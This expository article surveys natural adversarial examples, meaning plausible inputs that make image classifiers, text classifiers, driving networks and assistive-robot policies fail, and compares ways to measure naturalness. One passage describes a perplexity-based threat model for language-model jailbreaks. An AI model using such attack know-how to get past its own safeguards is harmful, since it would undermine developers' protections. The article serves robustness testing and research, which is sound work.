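# Natural adversarial examples: the trade-off between plausible and damaging test cases for learned policies

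## Why test a policy with plausible inputs?

A natural adversarial example is an input that makes a machine-learning system fail and could plausibly occur in ordinary use. Researchers first looked for such inputs in image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, and later in systems that act, such as robot arms, cars and software agents. These systems run on a *policy*, a learned rule that maps observations to actions. A tester who can change the inputs freely can make nearly any policy fail, so a failure is weak evidence of a problem unless something like it would also happen outside the test.

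He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, simulated a robot arm, fixed to a chair, that scratches an itch for the person sitting there. Only the person knows where the itch is, so the robot has to infer the spot as it works. They pointed out that the usual way of testing such a robot can mislead. A tester with full control of the simulated person might find a slight, oddly timed elbow twitch that sends the arm off course, though no patient would ever move like that. The same robot might do well when a real person slumps or shifts their weight, which are much larger changes. A tester who reported only the twitch would call the robot fragile, even though its users would disagree.

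A test can also miss real failures. If the tester only replays movements from the robot's training data, the robot passes, but an ordinary movement just outside that data may still make the arm hit someone's head.

### The parts of a test

The *system under test* is the policy whose failures the tester is looking for, and it stays fixed during the search. A *test case* is one input, scene, instruction or sequence of other agents' actions that the tester presents to the policy. A *rollout* is one complete run of the policy in its environment; in the itch task it lasts 100 time steps, about 15 seconds. At each step the environment returns a *reward*, a number that measures how well the task is going. Scratching the right spot raises the reward, and touching the person anywhere else lowers it.

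Because the person responds to the robot from moment to moment, a recording of a person would make a poor test case. He and colleagues use a second policy instead, written $\pi_H$, which controls the simulated person, and they pair it with the robot's policy $\pi_R$. The score of the pair is the total reward of a rollout, averaged over many rollouts:

$$R(\pi_R,\pi_H)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t,a^R_t,a^H_t)\Big]$$

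Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, and $a^R_t$ and $a^H_t$ are the actions of the robot and the person. The tester wants a $\pi_H$ that makes the score low. If $\pi_H$ is unrestricted, finding one is too easy to be very informative, because very unnatural motions break most policies.

### The size limit

For image classifiers the standard restriction is a limit on the size of the change. Let $x$ be a picture with the correct label $y$, and let $L$ be the loss, a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse. The tester looks for the most damaging change $\delta$ within the limit $\epsilon$:

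$$\delta^{*}=\underset{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x+\delta,\,y)$$

The double bars denote a norm, a measure of size. The most common choice is the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), $\epsilon = 0.1$ means that no pixel value changes by more than a tenth of the range.

A linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, shows most simply why such small changes do so much damage. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the argument. The worst change moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight. If the picture has $n$ pixels and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the total moves by $\epsilon m n$. The damage therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel's change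 stays the same.

For example, suppose a picture has 784 pixels (28 by 28), the weights all have magnitude 0.05, and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The total shifts by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. If it started at 2, which the logistic formula converts to 88% confidence in the right answer, it drops to −1.92 and the confidence drops to 13%. If every pixel instead moves by 0.1 up or down at random, most of the movements cancel. The total then typically shifts by about 0.14, and the confidence stays between 87% and 89%.

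Real classifiers behave similarly. Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99% with $\epsilon = 0.25$, a change that leaves the digits easy for people to read. The same method works for a neural network, which is not linear, with the gradient of the loss in place of the weights.

More than a decade later, nobody has solved the problem. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report a standard network that labels 94.78% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but 0% once an attack may shift each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. They also found that the pictures the network confidently assigns to a single category spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of the space of possible images, while natural photographs of one category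 occupy roughly 20. They suggest that this may cause the vulnerability, because if the network's "cat" region fills nearly the whole space, every picture lies close to it. This is also a problem for an unrestricted search, since most of the images the network would confidently call a cat are noise that no camera will ever record.

### Where size stops working

For images, a small limit on how much each pixel can change keeps the right answer the same and makes the change hard to see. A picture of a cat with every pixel nudged by one percent still shows a cat. But even for images, such a limit is an imprecise measure of how noticeable a change is. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, note that sliding a picture sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person but, for most pictures, is a large change under any of the usual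 norms.

Human movement has no such convenient unit. Joints move at different speeds and over different ranges, so a change of the same number of degrees may be a jolt at one joint and an everyday gesture at another. A person who reaches out half a second later than usual also changes a whole stretch of recorded positions without doing anything strange. He and colleagues replace raw distance with a *divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, but they still find it unclear where to set a fixed limit.

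The same difficulty arises in traffic. A car that reaches a junction ten seconds late is far from its recorded position but looks normal. Moving the same car half a metre sideways on a narrow road may put it in the oncoming lane.

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) observe in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* that text can't be changed imperceptibly, because it comes in discrete units. The size of an edit also doesn't show whether the right answer has changed, since adding "not" can reverse it and a complete rewrite can preserve the meaning. The changes worth testing are the ones a speaker might make. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier was given a sentence about a man in shorts grilling, and it correctly marked "The man is walking his dog" as a contradiction. When the second sentence became "The person is walking a dog", the classifier switched its answer to entailment, meaning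 that the grilling sentence implied the dog-walking one.

### Attackers and ordinary users

The right restriction on test inputs also depends on the purpose of the test. Security testing assumes an attacker, while reliability testing looks for failures that ordinary use will produce.

An attacker does not have to act naturally, and often does not have to be subtle. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attacks by what the attacker must preserve. Someone who streams a pirated boxing match can crop and distort the picture as much as viewers will tolerate. Someone on a building's blacklist needs a disguise that the guards take for a real face. A spammer only needs the advertisement to arrive, and a thief with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its camera. The strictest rule is that no human may be able to tell the altered input from the original. This rule comes closest to the standard limit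 on the size of a change, but in 2018 Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system whose attackers would have to obey it. A vandal who wants to confuse self-driving cars can knock over a stop sign, which works better than engineering an invisible pattern for it.

A security test therefore has to specify what the attacker can do and what they know about the system, then find the worst result within those limits. How often a failure appears in ordinary data hardly matters. A failure that would never occur by chance is serious if an attacker can produce it on demand, and more serious if it works repeatedly or carries over to other models. A reliability test needs data on ordinary use, a measure of how plausible each failure is given that data, and eventually an estimate of how often users will encounter it. A failure that requires a one-in-a-trillion input can be given the lowest priority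 in reliability testing.

A designer may have to choose between protecting a policy from attackers and making it reliable on ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of image classifiers in which extra protection against size-limited attacks lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary pictures. The better of the two protected models is preferable to the unprotected one only if such attackers appear at least 7.1% of the time. But the two goals overlap. Both wind and vandals can knock down stop signs, and an attacker can submit ordinary inputs until one of them fails. Fixing plausible failures also keeps attackers from exploiting them.

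A test input is natural if it fits what the system would ordinarily meet, and stealthy if an observer wouldn't notice the tampering. People often use the two words interchangeably, as von Stein remarks in *NaturalADV*, a 2025 workshop poster on self-driving cars. However, a faint pixel pattern is stealthy even though it would never occur by itself, and a fallen stop sign is natural even though it is easy to notice.

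People search for natural adversarial examples mostly to make policies more reliable, using a method from security. Testing the robot with a few dozen ordinary users would reveal its common failures but probably miss the rare ones. An optimiser that tries to lower the robot's reward can search for rare failures directly, provided it is restricted to movements people might make. The word "adversarial" refers to this optimiser and doesn't imply that the patient wants the robot to fail.

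### Two meanings of "natural adversarial example"

Zhao and colleagues use "natural adversarial example" for an input that a program generates under a constraint that it be plausible. They train a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture or sentence, and a second network that turns a picture or sentence back into a list. To find a failure near a given picture, they convert the picture into its list of numbers, try nearby lists, and keep the closest one whose picture the classifier labels differently. The result looks like something a person might have produced. One of their examples is a handwritten 5 with a fainter vertical stroke, which a digit classifier labels as a 3.

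In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) use "natural adversarial example" to mean a real, unmodified photograph that classifiers get wrong. They collected such photographs in a dataset called ImageNet-A.

Whether a test case is real or generated affects what a failure proves. A real photograph shows something that happened, so testers don't have to argue that it could. A generated example is only as plausible as the model or measure behind it, a caveat that He and colleagues attach to their simulated people. But real examples cover only what somebody has already recorded, which is a severe limit when testing a policy, because the person in the recording was reacting to a different robot or to none. Testers can instead generate cases built around the robot they are testing.

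Recent papers mix the two meanings. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) defines natural adversarial samples as natural images on which the classifier $f$ disagrees with a perfect human judge $\mathcal{O}$, that is, $\{x\in\mathcal{I}_N : f(x)\neq\mathcal{O}(x)\}$ with $\mathcal{I}_N$ the set of natural images. It then gives the same name to the synthetic images its method generates to resemble those errors. *VENOM* (2025) uses the term for synthetic images that start from random noise, not for altered versions of existing images. *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) used "natural adversarial images" to mean misclassified real images that the classifier would classify correctly after an imperceptible change.

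### Comparing test cases on two scales

A tester who requires test cases to be plausible has two scores for each one. Its *naturalness* is how plausible it is under a stated measure and relative to stated reference data. Its *adversarial effectiveness* is how badly it makes the system perform. No formula converts one score into the other, but testers can still compare test cases by Pareto dominance. One test case dominates another if it is at least as natural and at least as damaging, and better on at least one of the two scores.

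Three results from von Stein's poster show how this works. The tested system was a network that steers a simulated car. Each test case was a patch in the driving scene, like a billboard, showing a picture that might push the car off course. Naturalness here means the structural similarity between that picture and a harmless one, where 1 means identical. This measure is narrow but adequate for the example.

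| Patch | Similarity to the harmless picture | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 53% |
| B | 0.21 | 22% |
| C | 0.33 | 18% |

Patch A dominates patch B because it looks more like the harmless picture and causes more crashes, so a tester can drop B. Oddly, A looks more like the picture even though the search that produced it ignored similarity, while the search that produced B gave similarity a small weight. In the table, A causes almost three times as many crashes as C, but C looks more natural, so which one is more worrying depends on how much implausibility the tester will tolerate.

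The frontier consists of the test cases that no other case dominates, here A and C. For human policies, He and colleagues call this the *natural-adversarial frontier* and approximate it with an algorithm called RIGID. They don't have to fix a limit on naturalness in advance, because the frontier records the worst damage the search found at every level of naturalness. But the search can miss cases, so a computed frontier can understate the damage that plausible inputs could do. For example, a new patch with a similarity of 0.40 and a crash rate of 60% would dominate all three in the table.

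## How can naturalness be measured?

The billboard test scored each picture's naturalness by comparing it with a harmless picture. Other measures compare the test case with an original, a statistical model, a collection of recordings, a list of rules, or what a person expects to see. These comparisons need different data and fail in different ways, so the same test case can look ordinary under one measure and bizarre under another.

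### Distance from an original

The simplest measure is how far the test case $x'$ lies from the unaltered input $x$:

$$\|x'-x\|_p=\Big(\sum_i |x'_i-x_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p=2$, the $L_p$ distance between an original input and its altered version is the ordinary straight-line distance. As $p$ grows, the largest single change counts for more, and in the limit it is the only one that counts. Bounding the distance in that case gives the usual cap on how much any pixel can change in tests of image classifiers. For text, testers often count the altered words.

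A norm compares pictures pixel by pixel and ignores how the pixels fit together. Structural similarity, the score in the billboard test, compares small windows of the two pictures instead:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,x')=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness in a window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the brightness, $\sigma_{xx'}$ is the covariance between the two windows, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. The score for the whole picture is the average over its windows. LPIPS, a learned alternative, runs both pictures through a neural network and measures how much the network's internal responses differ.

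These measures are easy to apply because they need only one original, but like any limit on the size of a change, they can count an ordinary change as unnatural. A scratched, faded traffic sign differs a great deal from a new one, but drivers pass such signs every day. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) describes a method that generates this kind of damage to make image classifiers fail. As the damage increased, the attack succeeded more often and the structural similarity to the clean sign fell. Yet 32 people who rated the signs' realism from 1 to 5 gave the damaged ones scores close to those of real signs. A tester who required high similarity would have rejected some of the cases most worth testing. However, the panel was small and its significance test compared attack methods with one another, so it doesn't establish that people find the damaged signs as realistic as real ones.

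### Likelihood under a model

A tester with enough ordinary data can fit a probability model $p$ to it and score a test case by its log-density, $\log p(x)$. This removes the need for an original. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, applied the idea to driving pictures that software had edited to show fog, rain, snow or night. They ran real photographs of each condition through a network that converts a picture into a list of numbers $z$, and fitted a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to the results. The squared Mahalanobis distance then measures how far an edited picture lies from the real ones:

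$$d^2(z)=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

Apart from a constant, this is −2 times the log-density. Ruck and colleagues used a relative version of the distance, which corrects for features shared by all kinds of pictures.

Log-density can mislead badly when a test case has many parts. Suppose that small random pushes disturb a simulated arm at each of 100 time steps. In the reference data the pushes are independent and Gaussian, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If we drop the constant, the log-density of a sequence of pushes is

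$$\log p(x)=-\tfrac12\sum_{t=1}^{100}x_t^2$$

The largest push and the likelihood can rank two test cases differently. In one case, a push of size 1 acts in the same direction at each of 100 steps. In the other, a single push of size 5 acts at one step and nothing happens at the other 99. Judged by the largest push, the steady case is much milder, at 1 against 5. But its log-density is −½ × 100 × 1² = −50, while the single push has −½ × 5² = −12.5, so the single push is far more natural by likelihood.

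This ranking looks even stranger when we compare both cases with actual noise. In a typical noise sequence, the squares of the 100 pushes add up to about 100, which gives a log-density of about −50, usually within 7 either way. The steady push therefore has the same density as ordinary noise, even though noise would practically never push 100 times in the same direction. The single push has a much higher density because the arm is at rest for the other 99 steps, but noise that quiet would occur less than once in ten trillion sequences. A sequence with no pushes has the highest density of all, although the noise never produces one.

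### Likely and typical

Density is probability per unit of volume, and the region near the centre of a high-dimensional distribution has very little volume. A Gaussian vector with $d$ independent components, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, almost always has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) uses this standard result to detect unusual inputs. For the 100 pushes, this length is 10. Nearly all the sequences that the noise produces lie in the *typical set*, a thin shell at that distance from the centre. The steady push has length 10 and lies in this shell, while the single push has length 5 and lies much closer to the centre.

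Image models show the same effect. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) cites a model, trained on small pictures of clothing, that assigned an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, though nobody ever saw the model generate one. The paper proposes a typicality test instead, which a set of inputs passes if its average log-density is close to the average for the model's own samples. Such a test would reject the single push and accept the steady one. One known limitation is that it can't detect a source of data whose typical set lies inside the model's own.

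To catch the steady push, a tester has to look at the pattern of the pushes. Neighbouring pushes in independent noise are unrelated, so if the tester multiplies each push by the next and adds up the 99 products, the total should be near 0, usually within 10. For the steady push it is 99. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) moves from typicality to a white-noise test, which checks for such patterns. The single push passes this test with a total of 0, so a tester needs both tests.

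| | Steady push | Single push | Typical noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest push | 1 | 5 | about 2.7 |
| Length | 10 | 5 | about 10 |
| Log-density | −50 | −12.5 | −50, give or take 7 |
| Sum of neighbouring products | 99 | 0 | 0, give or take 10 |

The typical set is hard to describe outside simple examples like this one. *Further Analysis* discusses training a model to convert the data back into simple noise and running the test on that noise instead. This may require a much more accurate model, and much more data, than generating plausible-looking pictures. Many testers will therefore have only density to go by, and an optimiser constrained only to keep density high can produce one sharp push in an otherwise motionless scene.

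### Perplexity

Likelihood for text needs an adjustment for length, because every additional word lowers the probability of the whole. Perplexity makes this adjustment by averaging. A language model assigns each token (a word or part of a word) a probability given the tokens before it, and the perplexity of $n$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL}=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})}\Big)^{1/n}$$

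If a model assigns four tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25, their product is 0.0025. The inverse is 400, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 400, about 4.5. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among four or five equally likely tokens. If a rare word with probability 0.0001 replaces the third token, the perplexity rises to about 25. In a 100-token text with the same initial perplexity, the same substitution would only raise it from 4.5 to 4.8. Because one strange word can have so little effect on the perplexity of a long text, it helps to compute perplexity over short stretches.

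The result also depends on which model supplies the probabilities. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) sets a common standard for comparing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks range from fluent text to gibberish. The paper's threat model, or definition of what an attacker may do, counts a jailbreak only if its text could plausibly occur.

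Boreiko and colleagues decided against using a large language model to measure naturalness. Perplexities from different models aren't comparable, a particular value is hard to explain, and adversarial inputs can fool a neural network. The values also take a lot of computation, and they argue that a system could then appear robust only because attacking it takes too much computing time.

They used an N-gram model instead, which predicts each token from the $N-1$ tokens before it by counting. With $N=2$, a bigram model, the probability is

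$$P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})=\frac{C(w_{n-1},w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

where $C$ is the number of occurrences in the training text. The counts came from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts and program code. The researchers added 1 to the count of every pair, since a pair with zero probability would make the perplexity infinite. Anyone can look up which pair of tokens made a text score badly and how rare that pair is.

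They computed perplexity over windows of eight tokens (seven pairs) and set the limit at 38,276, the value that 99.9% of held-out natural text stays under. This limit also let through 99.9% of the prompts in a separate collection of instructions. It is very loose, because a window passes even if its pairs have an average probability of only 1 in 38,000. That suits a filter that should hardly ever reject real text, but the 99.9% figure doesn't measure how much unnatural text also gets through. A bigram model also considers only adjacent tokens, so a nonsensical sentence can pass if each word plausibly follows the one before.

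A tighter limit on perplexity would be harder to transfer between kinds of text. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) reports that perplexities differed so much between datasets that they were hard to interpret.

### A discriminator's score

Human motion has no equivalent of a trillion-token corpus. He and colleagues measured naturalness with a *discriminator*, a classifier that learns to tell reference motions from the motions of the adversarial policy, the one that controls the simulated person during the search. Let $p(\tau)$ be the density of a trajectory $\tau$ (a recorded sequence of movements) under the reference distribution, and $q(\tau)$ its density under the adversarial policy. Training pushes the discriminator's score $D$ towards −1 for reference motions and +1 for adversarial ones:

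$$\min_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\big[(D(\tau)-1)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p}\big[(D(\tau)+1)^2\big]$$

Each trajectory contributes $q(D-1)^2+p(D+1)^2$ to this loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best possible score:

$$D^{*}(\tau)=\frac{q(\tau)-p(\tau)}{q(\tau)+p(\tau)}$$

A motion three times as common under the adversarial policy as in the reference data scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5, and one equally common in both scores 0. He et al. define the naturalness of an adversarial policy as the share of its trajectories that score below 0, which the discriminator classifies as reference motions.

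The tester doesn't have to define natural motion, but does have to choose which features the discriminator receives. For the itch task, He and colleagues recommend the robot's poses and velocities, and the contact forces. The reference data consisted of 40 runs from simulated people, ten minutes in total. With so little data, the discriminator will probably classify an ordinary movement as unnatural if the data doesn't include it.

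The score also depends on the adversarial policy, which changes during the search while the discriminator retrains against it. The same score from two searches may therefore mean different things. If the adversarial policy imitated the reference data perfectly, the ideal score would be exactly 0 for every motion, and whether a motion actually scored above or below 0 would depend on chance in training.

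### Divergences

A divergence compares the two distributions as wholes. The two that matter most here are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|p)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\Big[\log\frac{q(\tau)}{p(\tau)}\Big],\qquad \chi^2(q\|p)=\int\frac{(q(\tau)-p(\tau))^2}{p(\tau)}\,d\tau$$

Both measures are zero when the distributions are identical and grow when the adversarial policy often does things that are rare in the reference data. Nobody can compute them directly for neural network policies, because the densities are unknown. A discriminator avoids this problem because it needs only samples.

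For the KL divergence, the discriminator minimises a logistic loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\big[\log(1+e^{-D(\tau)})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p}\big[\log(1+e^{D(\tau)})\big]$$

For each trajectory, the minimum is at $D=\log(q/p)$. The KL divergence is the average of this quantity over the adversarial policy's motions, so it equals the discriminator's average score on those motions.

The least-squares discriminator from the previous section has a less tidy interpretation. He and colleagues' main text equates its ideal result with $\chi^2(q\|p)$, but the derivation in their appendix leads somewhere else. The squares of the ideal scores, averaged over each of the two sets and added together, come to

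$$\int\frac{(q(\tau)-p(\tau))^2}{q(\tau)+p(\tau)}\,d\tau$$

This measure is twice the chi-squared divergence between the adversarial policy and an even mixture of both distributions. It cannot exceed 2, whereas the plain chi-squared divergence has no upper limit.

Suppose a simulated patient can only reach or twitch, and the adversarial policy makes the patient twitch half the time. The table shows how the three measures change as twitches become rarer in the reference data.

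| Twitches in the reference data | KL | Chi-squared | Least-squares version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 1.78 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 1.61 | 24.3 | 0.63 |
| none | infinite | infinite | 0.67 |

The last row matters most for a search with ten minutes of reference data. Under the plain divergences, any movement missing from the reference distribution makes the policy infinitely unnatural, even if real patients often move that way. The least-squares version gives missing movements a limited penalty, so the search can still explore them. But it also allows movements that are missing because no patient would make them.

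All three are averages, so they describe a policy as a whole and can hide what it does in individual runs. If one reference run in a million contains a violent lunge, and the adversarial policy lunges in one run out of 100, the KL divergence is only 0.08 and the least-squares version 0.01, because the other 99 runs are normal, but the chi-squared divergence is 100. These figures assume a perfectly trained discriminator, and a real one only approximates them.

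### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of samples without training a discriminator. It uses a kernel $k$, a function that is near 1 for similar trajectories and near 0 for dissimilar ones. He and colleagues used the common choice $k(x,y)=\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2h^2)$, where the width $h$ sets how close two trajectories must be to count as similar. The squared discrepancy is

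$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are two independent reference trajectories and $y$ and $y'$ two independent adversarial ones. If trajectories resemble others in their own set more than they resemble those in the other set, the result is positive.

The tester's choice of $h$ can change the conclusion. Suppose all reference trajectories are identical, all adversarial ones are identical, and the two lie a distance $d$ apart. The formula becomes $2-2\exp(-d^2/2h^2)$. At a distance of a tenth of $h$ this is 0.01, so MMD barely reflects the difference. At a distance of $h$ it is 0.79. At five times $h$ it is practically at its maximum of 2, so it cannot distinguish larger distances. A value of $h$ that suits a slow shoulder joint may therefore be useless for a fast wrist joint.

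He and colleagues repeated their search with MMD in place of the discriminator. In some settings, the MMD search was worse at finding policies that were both natural and damaging, but the comparison favoured the discriminator because it scored naturalness for both searches. The MMD search also found failures that the original search had missed, and He and colleagues suggest combining several measures.

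### Rules and physical limits

When data are scarce, a tester can write down limits instead. If $g_i(x)$ is a quantity such as the speed of a joint and $c_i$ is its limit, a typical penalty is

$$\text{penalty}(x)=\sum_i w_i\max(0,\;g_i(x)-c_i)$$

with weights $w_i$ for the seriousness of each violation. The tester needs only expert knowledge and can explain every rejection. Rules are also good at protecting *validity*, the condition that a test case still poses the same solvable task. If the itch lies beyond the robot's reach, no policy could scratch it, and a simple check on distance removes the case.

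However, all behaviour within the limits receives the same penalty of zero. A car that brakes as hard as its tyres allow on an empty motorway breaks no physical rule, although hardly any driver would do it. The elbow twitch that sends the robot off course could also stay within every joint limit. To exclude such cases, the tester has to add rules about context, and each new rule may also exclude something that real people do.

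### Asking people

All these formulas stand in for a judgement that people can make directly. A panel can rate how real each test case looks, but the average means little without a comparison, because people also doubt real things. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, therefore require that altered images $x'$ receive nearly the same average human rating $R_H$ as the originals:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')]-\mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]\big|\le\Delta$$

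A natural test case resembles the data that the original inputs came from. If that data consists of old, badly lit photographs, the test case should look old and badly lit too.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) compared nine methods that make text classifiers fail by replacing words. They used more than 3,000 texts of up to 50 words from film and business reviews, and recruited 378 adults, about half of them through a paid crowdsourcing site. Each participant read five original and five altered texts in random order, decided whether each review was positive or negative, and judged whether a computer had altered it.

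Participants thought a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. They gave the intended label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals, so the replacements had sometimes changed the right answer. Naturalness and validity didn't always go together. Participants suspected only 50.6% of the texts from the BAE method, one of the lowest rates, but gave the intended label to just 55.4%, little better than chance. They suspected 63.9% of the texts from the Kuleshov method but gave the intended label to 86.8%.

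The study also found that two automatic measures did not always match readers' judgments. The number of replaced words correlated with readers' suspicion but didn't predict whether they would still give the intended label. A rule-based grammar checker found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while readers reported errors in 38.9%. As the number of replacements increased, the checker found more errors but readers reported fewer.

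These results may not extend to longer or more formal writing. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), people with experience of academic writing found synonym replacements in academic text hard to detect, even when they knew someone had tampered with it. They easily spotted altered punctuation once they could see the clean version next to it. Human judgments of naturalness therefore depend partly on what the tester shows the judges.

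*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 20 papers that claimed their attacks looked natural or stealthy, and found that 11 had no experiment to support the claim. Li and colleagues then made 2,688 pictures of cars in a driving simulator, some unaltered and others carrying patterns from five published attacks. At least ten of the 126 participants viewed each picture for 2.5 seconds and rated its naturalness from 1 to 5. Unaltered cars averaged 3.93, and the most natural attack averaged 2.77.

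Changing the viewing conditions raised naturalness by up to 34.73%. One attack looked less natural than another overall but more natural from ten metres away or from certain angles, so comparing them from a single viewpoint could easily have given the wrong ranking.

Li and colleagues also compared automatic measures with the human ratings using rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Structural similarity had a correlation of 0.46, and LPIPS, the learned measure, had 0.11. A network that they trained on the human ratings reached 0.75, but its correlation was 0.43 on 504 real photographs. On the same photographs, structural similarity had a correlation of 0.36 and LPIPS −0.27, so pictures that LPIPS scored as more natural tended to look less natural to people.

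### Newer attacks and automated judges

People still rate images altered with newer image generators as less real than unaltered photographs. Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks that recolour or regenerate parts of a photograph, three of them built on modern image generators. Each of their 346 participants rated 50 real and 50 altered images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The tolerance $\Delta$ was 0.2, but the average ratings of real and altered images differed by 1.1 even for the most convincing attack.

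They used an equivalence test, which assumes the difference is too large and accepts equivalence only if the data rule that out. With an ordinary significance test, even a clear difference may fail to reach significance if a small panel provides few ratings. A tester could then mistake a lack of evidence for proof that the images look real.

Automatic scores ranked the six attacks in almost the reverse order to people. The attack with the best combined score covers pictures in garish colour, and people found it the least convincing. Sample size may explain part of this, because several of the scores compare whole collections of images, and on some of these scores small collections tend to look further from the originals. The collections contained only successful attacks, about 2,700 images for the garish method and 240 for the one that people found most convincing. But scores for individual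 images did poorly too, and even the best of them rarely had a correlation with human ratings above 0.3. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* also reports weak correlations between automatic scores and human judgement for text.

Large AI models can judge naturalness more cheaply than people. Fazlija and colleagues gave the images to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures, at a cost of about $5 per attack, compared with £215 for a human panel. The model recognised 96% of the real images and flagged 89% to 95% of the altered images from four attacks, but only 29% of those from the attack that people found most convincing. A screen like this can remove obvious failures, but it is least reliable for the most natural cases, which are the ones a tester cares about.

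Ruck and colleagues used a jury of three such models and first measured how often it accepted real photographs of bad weather. If the jury accepts 93.3% of real rain pictures, as in their example, then edited pictures with a 93% acceptance rate are almost as natural as the jury can measure. They haven't yet compared the jury's judgements with people's.

Human ratings are also imperfect, because they depend on what else the panel sees. In the *SCOOTER* experiments, real photographs averaged between 0.92 and 1.03 when shown alongside the four less convincing attacks, but only 0.72 and 0.59 alongside the two that used more convincing images. Ratings also measure whether something looks real, not how often it happens.

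*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) illustrates the second problem. People and language models rewrote personal statements to mislead a classifier that separates truthful statements from deceptive ones. A separate group of 349 participants judged whether the rewrites followed realistically from short summaries of the originals. The human rewrites scored lower than the originals, but the language models' rewrites did not. This shows that generated text can satisfy a panel better than text written by people. It doesn't discredit human ratings, because people trying to fool a classifier aren't writing as they normally would.

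People are also too slow to rate every case during a search. Each adversarial policy in He and colleagues' experiments took about half a million time steps to train, so the discriminator scored the motions. Groups of five users checked a sample of the results afterwards.

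## How is a search for failures kept plausible?

A naturalness score ranks test cases that a tester already has. To find new cases that are both plausible and damaging, the tester has to build plausibility into the search. Image researchers have searched among real photographs or among pictures a generator can produce. They have also searched more freely and penalised, rejected or repaired implausible results.

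### Filtering real photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A by discarding photographs that a classifier labeled correctly. They used only 200 of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Because confusing two breeds of terrier proves little about a classifier, they chose categories in which a mistake would be glaring, such as confusing a Persian cat with a candle.

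They downloaded photographs that users of iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites had labelled. Two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, then classified ten crops of each photograph. The researchers deleted a photograph if the networks labelled any crop correctly, or if either network gave the right category more than 15% confidence. To keep the mistakes varied, they allowed each confusion, such as cat for lynx, at most 15 times. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the categories picked out clear pictures that showed only one category. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the first filter and 1,452 the second, and the students chose 80. The full dataset has 7,500 pictures.

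Ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on standard photographs from these categories. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%, and DeiT-base, a larger network with a different design, scored 28.2%. The researchers estimated that their graduate students scored about 90%. The networks date from 2020 or earlier, so these scores don't show how current models perform. Researchers still use the dataset to test robustness, for example in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) and *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026).

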